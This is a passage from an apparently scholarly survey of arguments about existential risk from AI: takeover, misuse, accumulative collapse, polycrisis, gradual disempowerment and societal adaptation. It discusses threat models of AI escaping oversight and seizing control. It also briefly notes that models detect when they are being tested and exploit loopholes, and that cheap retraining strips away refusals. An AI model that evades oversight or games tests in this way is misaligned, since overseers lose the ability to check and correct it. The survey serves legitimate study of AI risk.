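A more modest hope is that AI systems will be indifferent to humanity. They might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. Cappelen and colleagues accept that indifference would be enough for survival, but doubt that it would last, because if a company built a system that immediately left for space, its engineers would go back to work on one that stayed and did something useful.

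People who deny premise 4 often say that we can simply turn a dangerous system off. Nielsen answers that society could not easily turn off Facebook even if it did more harm than good, because too many people and powerful interests depend on it. He takes more seriously the idea of controlling AI through laws, norms and institutions, as we control other powerful actors, but this works only if those controls keep pace with what AI can do.

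Cappelen and colleagues make a more general case against oversight. Every safeguard depends at some point on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. A 0.1% chance of destruction each year, for example, becomes a chance of about 63% over a thousand years.

That calculation assumes that the risk never falls. In a 2019 talk, Ord argued that humanity should aim to reduce the risk each century. If it started at 1% and halved every century, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to improve less smoothly. Even if AI helps people make AI safer, new capabilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards against them, and over thousands of years a few such periods could be enough. So the disagreement over premise 4 is partly about whether safety can almost always stay ahead of capability.

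The remaining story, a ban, is more a response to the argument than an objection to it. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could persuade governments to act, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. A ban would also become harder as people came to rely on AI in their work and private lives.

Two of the four stories, the ban and oversight, depend largely on institutions. People who hold the capability view can therefore accept that humanity's survival might depend on governance, but they reject the disputed definition's account of why governance is needed.

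### Putting numbers on survival

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. If $s_i$ is the chance that layer $i$ works given that the earlier layers have failed, then

$$P(\text{destruction}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

They calculate the result for several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
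|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's answer is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to bring the chance of destruction down to 5%.

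These figures clarify the structure of the disagreement, but they are not evidence about AI. They depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the moderate optimist added a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working, the answer would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%. The figures also cover a few thousand years, so they aren't directly comparable to Hubinger's estimate for a single decade.

Cappelen and colleagues define "destruction" to include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI systems govern the world but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki would count that future as permanent disempowerment if people could never reverse it.

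### Why Ord speaks of a single decisive event

The takeover argument covers how a catastrophe might happen, but not how quickly. Many people assume it would be sudden, partly because of how Ord describes existential catastrophes. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he says he means "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is "bad in sum". He writes that an existential catastrophe is by its nature "the point where we failed".

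By Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, so there should be a point after which good futures are no longer within reach. In a 2019 talk, he compared humanity to travellers on a crumbling ledge, who lose everything if they fall.

A decisive event in this sense need not be quick or dramatic, as Ord's example of a distant climate disaster shows. Some losses, such as the transfer of control in ten equal steps, have no obvious point of no return.

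Kasirzadeh states the conventional picture explicitly as the decisive risk hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, existential risks from superintelligent AI concern "abrupt large-scale events" that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The word "abrupt" makes it narrower than Ord's account, which requires only that the outcome be settled. Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis with the accumulative path.

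Her account of the decisive path relies on three assumptions. First, the disruption has a single source, a misaligned superintelligence. Second, it spreads quickly because finance, energy, manufacturing and communications are all connected to that system. Third, nothing counteracts it. When predators eat too many of their prey, they starve and their numbers fall, but a superintelligence that acquires more computers becomes better at acquiring still more, while people become less able to intervene.

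The last assumption is the hardest to accept. It restates premise 4 in terms of systems, and it implies that governments, rival companies and other AI systems could do little to resist. If they could slow the first system down, the catastrophe might still happen, but it would be less abrupt and people would have more chances to stop it.

A catastrophe can also be sudden without a superintelligence. Grey and Segerie call any rapid collapse "decisive" if it begins when connected systems pass a tipping point. Their small-scale example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. None of those programs was very intelligent, so a sudden catastrophe would not by itself show that the capability view was right.

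### Nielsen's argument without a rogue machine

Nielsen thinks the debate about AI takeover has distracted people from a more basic danger. In a talk published in April 2025, he supposes that superintelligent AI exists, outperforms people at almost any mental task, and can act in the physical world. He then asks what people could do with it.

Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks such a system to design a highly contagious and lethal virus and help release it. Such people have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. The cult made several attacks with chemical and biological weapons, which killed dozens of people. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million. In Nielsen's view,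 such groups have mostly lacked competence, which advanced AI could supply.

Nielsen doubts that companies can train their systems to refuse harmful requests for long, because armies, idealists and many open-source developers will want systems without such limits. Removing the limits may also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with obtaining pandemic agents.

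This example draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen frames it as the question of whether a "recipe for ruin" exists, meaning a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill all or nearly all of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but mirror bacteria are a possible candidate. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists who had been working towards them have publicly abandoned the research because of the danger.

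Nielsen's argument therefore keeps premise 1 but does not need premises 2 and 3, because the harmful goals can come from people and the machine may do exactly what its user asks. Finding rogue AI absurd is not enough reason to dismiss the argument. Nielsen thinks many people make this mistake, rejecting all existential risk from AI because they do not believe machines will turn on their makers.

His argument also points to a gap in two of the survival stories, alignment and oversight. A person could use an obedient system to destroy humanity even though the system itself has no such goal. Alignment, as Cappelen and colleagues use the term, would not prevent this, and oversight that looks only for systems with that goal would not detect it. Cappelen and colleagues mention misuse by terrorists as one route to destruction, but add that if AI gave only a little help to an already powerful group,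 one could attribute the disaster to another cause.

Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment research can increase the danger. Companies used human ratings to make ChatGPT more polite and useful, which helped make it a success and set off a race to build more powerful systems. This claim about incentives depends on how much the race sped up progress, so it could be false even if the rest of his argument is sound.

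Nielsen agrees with the objection that the real worry is scientific ingenuity and not AI, but replies that superintelligent systems might quickly uncover dangerous technologies that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never have found. This partly answers Benthall's point that someone might build the virus a little later anyway, since a delay of centuries would give people much more time to prepare. Nielsen's reply also makes risks harder to count separately. Ord said his one in six estimate came largely from engineered pandemics, AI and unforeseen dangers, but on Nielsen's account some of the risk from pandemics is also risk from AI.

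Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions will adapt. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic material and use AI to defend themselves. People have usually dealt with new technologies by responding to problems as they arise, and he expects this to work well in the short term. He worries that it will fail if capabilities improve too quickly, or if attack is much easier than defence. He comes close to the disputed definition because he thinks the governance needed is almost entirely absent today. But in his view capability creates the danger, and the lack of governance leaves people exposed to it.

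Nielsen's examples are also not necessarily existential catastrophes. He uses "xrisk" as shorthand for disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people as well as those that cause extinction. A virus that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million people alive. Showing that this was an existential catastrophe would require explaining why the survivors could not rebuild. For that, Nielsen relies mostly on the further deaths that war and failing infrastructure might cause.

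### What current systems can do

Neither argument is about today's AI systems, but both would be weaker if AI had stopped improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest international review of the evidence, and more than 100 experts helped to guide it. It appeared in February 2026 and mainly describes the systems of 2025. Leading systems had by then reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Systems released since then can handle much longer tasks.

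This progress suggests that AI has not yet reached a technical plateau, though it does not show how far AI will go. Bengio and colleagues found that performance was still uneven, and that systems able to answer expert science questions sometimes failed to count the objects in a picture. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

The evidence on biological weapons bears most directly on Nielsen's argument. In 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the companies could no longer rely on their models being too weak to help, though the tests did not show that a novice with AI can build a weapon. *Frontier AI Safety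 and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a more recent warning from an international group of experts that misuse requires less expertise as AI gets better at tasks such as designing pathogens.

For cyberattacks, there is evidence from actual use. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI tools in their operations. This shows that people do misuse capable systems when they can, but it is weak evidence about whether such attacks could cause irreversible harm to civilisation.

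According to the same review, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If one in ten million of them shared the aims of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, that would be 70 people. Wide access matters to Nielsen's argument because it makes a dangerous capability more likely to reach someone who wants to use it. But those 70 people could do little with a system that could not help them make a weapon, while a single person could be enough if the system were sufficiently capable.

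Evidence about premise 4 is harder to get, because no system has had the capabilities the premise describes. Tests of weaker systems are also becoming less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers may therefore release a model without discovering what it can do.

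## The accumulation view: harms from widespread AI add up

On the accumulation view, many AI systems in ordinary use each do limited harm, and the harms build on one another until society can no longer recover or change course. The takeover argument and Nielsen's argument both begin with AI powerful enough to end humanity, or to let some person do it, but the accumulation view doesn't require any single system to be that powerful. Of the views in academic work, it comes closest to defining existential risk from AI as irreversible harm from ungoverned deployment. Three papers develop the view in detail, though none adopts the whole definition. In all three, the hardest step is from serious harm to harm that humanity can never undo.

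### Harms that are nobody's fault

People often divide AI risks into misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out structural risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances in ways that can lead even competent, well-meaning people to make dangerous decisions.

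Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start and widen the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

One way to tell the categories apart is to ask whether the risk would change if one person behaved differently. A terrorist who decides against an attack removes a risk of misuse, and a more careful engineer may prevent an accident, but a structural risk stays much the same whoever is involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

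The categories overlap in practice. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit at the time. The crash was an accident, but commercial pressure made it more likely.

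The idea of structural risk clarifies the governance claim. If competition pushes everyone towards dangerous choices, better engineers are not enough, and someone has to change the rules for all the competitors at once. Legislatures and courts can do this within a country, but no authority can do it worldwide.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim that structural risks are existential. In their most serious example, AI helps one country track another's nuclear missiles and submarines. The other country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so escalate first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. But the danger in this example comes from the AI's ability to track these weapons.

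In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first presented in 2016), Liu, Lauta and Maas connected slow and indirect harms to human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. They argued that researchers had concentrated on single spectacular disasters and neglected combinations of duller failures that could have the same results. They wrote that superhuman intelligence in AI might be enough to cause an existential outcome but is not necessary.

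That sounds like the intelligence claim, but they added that human-level intelligence seems more than enough, and human-level AI is not mediocre. They were more cautious about unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda. These would not lead directly to catastrophe, but they could damage international cooperation so badly that countries failed to deal with other threats, such as engineered organisms and climate change.

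### From small disruptions to collapse

Kasirzadeh develops this kind of concern into her accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes it to collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission does little but the combined damage may be irreversible.

She describes the process in four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other:

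1. Perturbation: a small disturbance starts the process, such as a software bug in one model or corrupted data that several models share.
2. Propagation: the disturbance spreads to whatever depends on the first system.
3. Cascade: the effects grow as they spread. One system builds on another's mistake, or the disturbance returns to where it began and grows with each circuit.
4. Catastrophic transition: at some threshold, a small push changes the whole system abruptly, as glass shatters under increasing pressure.

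The accumulative path can therefore end as suddenly as the decisive one. What changes gradually is society's ability to absorb the next shock.

Kasirzadeh concentrates on the world's economic, political and military subsystems. In the economy, AI replaces routine mental work, and most of the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt. In politics, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Military uses of AI change relations between states, which affects the kinds of AI that states choose to build. Trouble in any of these areas can spread to the others.

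Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake material has made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, each with its own technology and financial system.

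Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Riots break out among people who have learned to distrust each other and their governments, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

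At this point Kasirzadeh calls recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she does not describe what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for total risk, the scenario concerns $P(C)$, the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Whether that catastrophe is existential depends on $1-Q$, the chance that humanity then fails to recover. If the chance of collapse were 10%, the existential risk from it would be 5% with an even chance of recovery and 0.5% with a 95% chance. The MISTER scenario gives little reason to prefer either figure.

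Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a collapse could now reach every region, leaving no unaffected neighbours to help, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

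The scenario's trigger is also a problem. In her general account, even a modest disturbance could bring down a society that had become fragile enough, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents might do enormous damage to a healthy society as well. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm in the scenario comes from accumulation and how much from one very effective attack.

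She also answers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful. She thinks the complexity is realistic and that the right response is to monitor many sectors for signs that they are approaching a threshold. But she does not say where the thresholds lie or how to recognise them, and proposes computer simulations as future work. Until someone does that work, her conclusion that the accumulative hypothesis is no less plausible than the decisive one is based on a coherent story without measurements to support it.

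### Bales's polycrisis

The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, does more to explain why recovery might fail. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales asks whether AI could cause one severe enough to be an existential catastrophe, in a future that he limits by three assumptions:

- Power remains spread among many people and institutions, and no single actor dominates the world.
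- AI speeds up social and technological change, but not so much that people can no longer respond, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
- AI agents become common, but none of them pursues a goal without limit, as the paperclip maximiser does.

These assumptions exclude most of what makes the takeover argument frightening, but they still allow for capable AI. Bales also assumes that AI will rapidly become more sophisticated, match or surpass people at many tasks, and play a central part in the economy.

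His argument has three claims. One, HARMS, is that AI will do several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some of these harms are easier to document than others. The WannaCry cyberattack, which did not need AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. On biological weapons, Bales judged in February 2025 that language models probably did not yet add much to the risk, but AI companies' own tests that year made this judgement less certain.

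According to INTERACTION, the harms make each other much worse. If $h_i$ is the harm that factor $i$ would do alone, and $H$ is the harm that all $n$ factors do together, the claim is that

$$H \gg \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Bales supports this mainly by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. He describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality can undermine the social contract, as frustrated people try to overthrow an elite they cannot join. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did when it left Britain's hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which gives them less reason to use their power to fix the wider problems. Disinformation can make it hard for people to agree on what the problem is.

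This mechanism is the best part of the argument because it doesn't depend on a particular chain of events. An attack that a competent government could contain may do lasting damage when the government is overstretched and people don't believe what it says.

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and describes three paths to one. In the first, the owners of AI use it to gain more and more power, while automated armies and surveillance protect them from everyone else. In the second, systemic control loss, competition leads companies and states to hand most decisions to AI. The systems then pursue the interests of narrow groups, or easily measured targets such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. The third is an AI takeover that a healthy society would have defeated.

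Bales allows these later events to break his opening assumptions, so a world that begins with many centres of power may end with one. This is consistent, because the assumptions describe where the process starts, but the model's final stage then resembles the dangers they seemed to exclude.

It also exposes the gap between serious and permanent harm. Bales writes that extreme concentration of power might destroy humanity's potential if it persists for the long term, and says much the same of systemic control loss. He gives reasons to expect both to last: those who benefit would resist change, any group that stopped using AI would fall behind, and people might lose the skills they needed to take over again. These reasons show that a bad situation could last a long time, but not that it would never end.

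Bales's model supports taking polycrisis seriously, but it cannot show that polycrisis is likely or that it is more likely than takeover, and he does not claim that it can. He compares his method to that of NASA, whose engineers look for plausible ways a mission could fail without trying to prove that it will. He deliberately leaves out most of what could go well. For instance, AI might help defenders more than attackers, and a dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI, which would reduce other harms too. Any estimate of the probability of polycrisis would have to include these possibilities.

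### When institutions no longer need people

The slow transfer of decisions to AI, one of the four test cases, involves no collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how it could happen.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The more important part, they argue, is that these systems need people in order to function, which is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society where this wasn't true.

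In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to labour. A company that produced nothing people wanted would not last. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because they do useful work too.

States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given governments a reason to educate their citizens and, in many cases, to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. But "rentier states", which live mainly on income from resources such as oil, depend less on taxing their citizens and can pay less attention to them.

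Culture has been more loosely constrained. Ideas can spread even when they harm the people who hold them, but communities that adopted a sufficiently destructive ideology tended to fail, and the ideology disappeared with them.

AI could remove all of these constraints if it did people's work better or more cheaply. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. The process could begin before AI could do the work, because students and employers have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to replace. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would need its citizens less, and automated police and armies would not refuse orders. Ideas that AI systems created and spread among themselves could survive even if they were disastrous for humans.

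Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because the economy stops maintaining what humans need to live. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction. Whether relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe depends more on values, though Kulveit and colleagues think it would be, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that humans would survive disempowerment for long.

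They give two main reasons why the loss could become effectively irreversible. One is that people would lose influence and the means of regaining it at the same time. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a revolution is much harder against an army of machines.

A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state later stops serving their interests, they have little to bargain with.

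These are good reasons to expect recovery to become harder over time, but they do not show that it ever becomes impossible. The example of rentier states shows that governments can become less responsive, but not that they must stay that way. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to fill this gap. It argues that once AI systems allocate public resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions cut it back until nobody can contest a decision. This explains how people could lose their power to object within those institutions, but the loss would be permanent only if people also had no way to replace the institutions.

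Some researchers have looked for early signs of gradual disempowerment in how people use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational disempowerment", in which relying on AI leaves someone with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. Merely deferring to an AI system does not count. If teams of people and AI systems outcompeted people working alone, while expressing values those people would not share, important work might drift away from what people want. But the study treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem, so chatbot users' habits are at most evidence about how it might begin.

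### Whether people would let it happen

A critic of Kulveit and colleagues argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their wages without losing control. If machines did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who would be people. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which films, books and ideas to pay for.

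The critic accepts that most people might lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to agree on a response. On this view, gradual disempowerment mostly turns into one of two familiar dangers, a small group with extreme power or AI systems with harmful goals. The critic guesses that humanity as a whole is about ten times as likely to suffer one of those outcomes as to lose power to technically aligned AI.

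The critic admits that this is a rough guess, but the objection is serious because Kulveit and colleagues say much more about how ordinary citizens would lose power than about how presidents and chief executives would. Even if the objection is right, a small group keeping its power permanently would resemble the worldwide dictatorship, which most researchers would count as an existential catastrophe.

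In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025), Kulveit answers replies of this kind in general by comparing them to a shell game, in which the object is always under another cup. People who worry about the economy expect the state to regulate it, people who worry about the state expect culture to restrain it, and so on. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but all these systems would be coming to rely less on people at the same time. A high tax on AI profits, for example, helps citizens only as long as the government wants to spend the money on them.

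Owning capital may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. This is a good reason to doubt that today's owners will stay in charge. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example fits the critic's prediction at least as well as the prediction that all of humanity will lose power.

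Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the developer wants, an aligned system can speed up disempowerment by helping a company replace its workers and lobby against regulation. An AI aligned with the interests of humanity as a whole would prevent disempowerment almost by definition. Truthful advice is useful under either definition, but an AI might truthfully advise that only a complete reform of government would help, which no single user could carry out.

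The critic also tries to construct the strongest version of the argument. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies, spread over several rival blocs, have systems that do not seek power but do not quite serve human interests. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who benefit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, and those who object fall behind economically. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected. It depends on many people choosing badly for a long time, even though better advice is available.

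Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Society could wait until it understood the danger better, then use powerful AI to help solve it. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the people who understood the problem best might have the least power to act.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what people do when they feel threatened. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, he criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Their scenarios show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how those technologies developed.

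Jedlička stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could create political movements and serious conflict before such AI exists. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity". He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

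The charge is partly fair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens in her account resist surveillance, though the government always responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and stop it. They answer that companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. A country that refused to go through Roland's door might end up weaker than the countries that did. Opposition exists in these scenarios but fails, and nobody has shown how strong it would have to be to succeed.

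Jedlička shows that present trends are a poor guide to the eventual outcome, which weakens any claim that the loss of control will be irreversible. He does not show that opposition would succeed. The social processes he lists include lock-in, in which a society becomes stuck on one path, and violent swings in attitude, so resistance might produce a worse outcome than a gradual loss of control.

### What the accumulation view needs from AI

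The papers by Kasirzadeh, Bales and Kulveit's group support part of the disputed definition. They all concern existential outcomes and give wide deployment a large part in causing them. They also treat weak institutions as part of the danger. The definition treats inadequate governance as a condition already present when AI is deployed, whereas on the accumulation view AI also makes governance worse, by exhausting officials, confusing voters or giving governments less reason to care about them. A country could therefore begin with adequate institutions and lose them, so passing good laws before deployment might not be enough.

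The papers argue that catastrophe does not require a sudden jump in capability, a single superintelligence, or a power-seeking machine. None of them supports the broader claim that machine intelligence is not the danger.

Kasirzadeh's account relies least on highly capable AI. Mass surveillance and disinformation do not require superhuman AI. But the MISTER scenario also includes AI that helps people with little expertise design pathogens, partly autonomous networks of devices that attack infrastructure, and systems that take over their own maintenance and even creative development, so that the promised new jobs never appear. She also recommends central oversight of advanced AI in addition to monitoring accumulating harms, which would make little sense if she thought capability did not matter.

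In Bales's model, capability and social weakness can partly substitute for each other. A society in a polycrisis is easier to take over, so an AI system could succeed with less capability. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms for the gap between AI and its overseers, polycrisis lowers $C_{\text{control}}$ while progress in AI raises $C_{\text{AI}}$. This is a reason to worry about systems less capable than those the takeover argument describes, though a more capable system would still be more dangerous.

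Gradual disempowerment depends most on AI capability. The "incremental" progress that Kulveit and colleagues describe is slow, but it continues until machines can compete with people in almost every role. If AI stayed mediocre, as Marcus expected, the argument would fail early, because employers who could not trust AI with a job would still need workers, and a government that still needed workers would have a reason to listen to them.

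## The adaptation view: harm depends on how fast societies can adjust

On the adaptation view, a technology harms a society when it brings change faster than people and institutions can adjust. Gradual disempowerment would be less frightening if it took two thousand years, because people would have time to notice that their governments no longer needed them, argue about it and write new constitutions. On this view, the same AI systems could do far more damage in a country that had not prepared for them than in one that had.

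Older technologies give the view some support. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that collisions between cars and pedestrians in Britain rose and later fell, as did the number of smokers. Speed limits and road-safety campaigns helped people live with cars without giving them up. Adjustment can be very slow, though. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known, and although they survived that delay, they might not survive an equally long one in response to another danger.

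The adaptation view could also make the governance claim less circular. If governance is adequate when institutions can notice and limit a harm before it grows beyond their control, an observer could in principle compare how fast the harm grows with how fast institutions respond before any disaster happens.

### Speed limits between the laboratory and the workplace

The best-known argument that societies will have time to adjust is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades, not that it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect the change to take this long because AI has to pass through several stages, and something limits the speed of each. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models,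 and companies turn these into applications. People and organisations then adopt the applications, and their use spreads through society, which economists call diffusion.

The argument depends least on the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the cost of computing and researchers' habit of crowding around fashionable ideas, but they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. AI's recent successes in mathematics and programming are therefore not enough to refute the argument.

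Turning a method into a useful product takes longer, especially where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving in realistic conditions, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because engineers could not let an unreliable car learn from its mistakes in traffic.

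Organisations can be slower still. The health-software company Epic developed a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

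Even safe technologies can take a long time to produce large benefits. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are too old to show how widely AI is used now, but they illustrate why the number of users is a poor measure of deployment scale, which also depends on how much people rely on the technology.

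### When use spreads faster than protection

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the speed at which people and institutions can adapt inherently limits the speed of diffusion. But a company that reorganises its work to profit from AI is making a different adjustment from a society that protects itself against the results. The company may finish years earlier, and criminals may not need to reorganise at all, so AI could still spread faster than society can protect itself.

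Their examples show both possibilities. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators introduced new automatic halts on trading. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest this was partly because it is easy to blame a crash on a car but very hard to trace a social problem to an algorithm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

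They also accept that regulation might come too late if people adopted AI very quickly for important tasks, though they had seen no example of this by 2025. Another exception is a company so powerful that it could "take down civilization with it" before going out of business. They leave out military AI, a large omission for a theory about catastrophic risk, because armies can face strong pressure to adopt a technology before they understand it.

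Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support only part of the disputed definition. They think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, and that power matters more than intelligence. But they expect slow social harms, such as inequality and the decline of the free press, to be extremely serious without being existential.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were asking more of institutions than before, writing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". The paper also announced a new research organisation, STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, although in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They still think that human and organisational change will set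 the pace.

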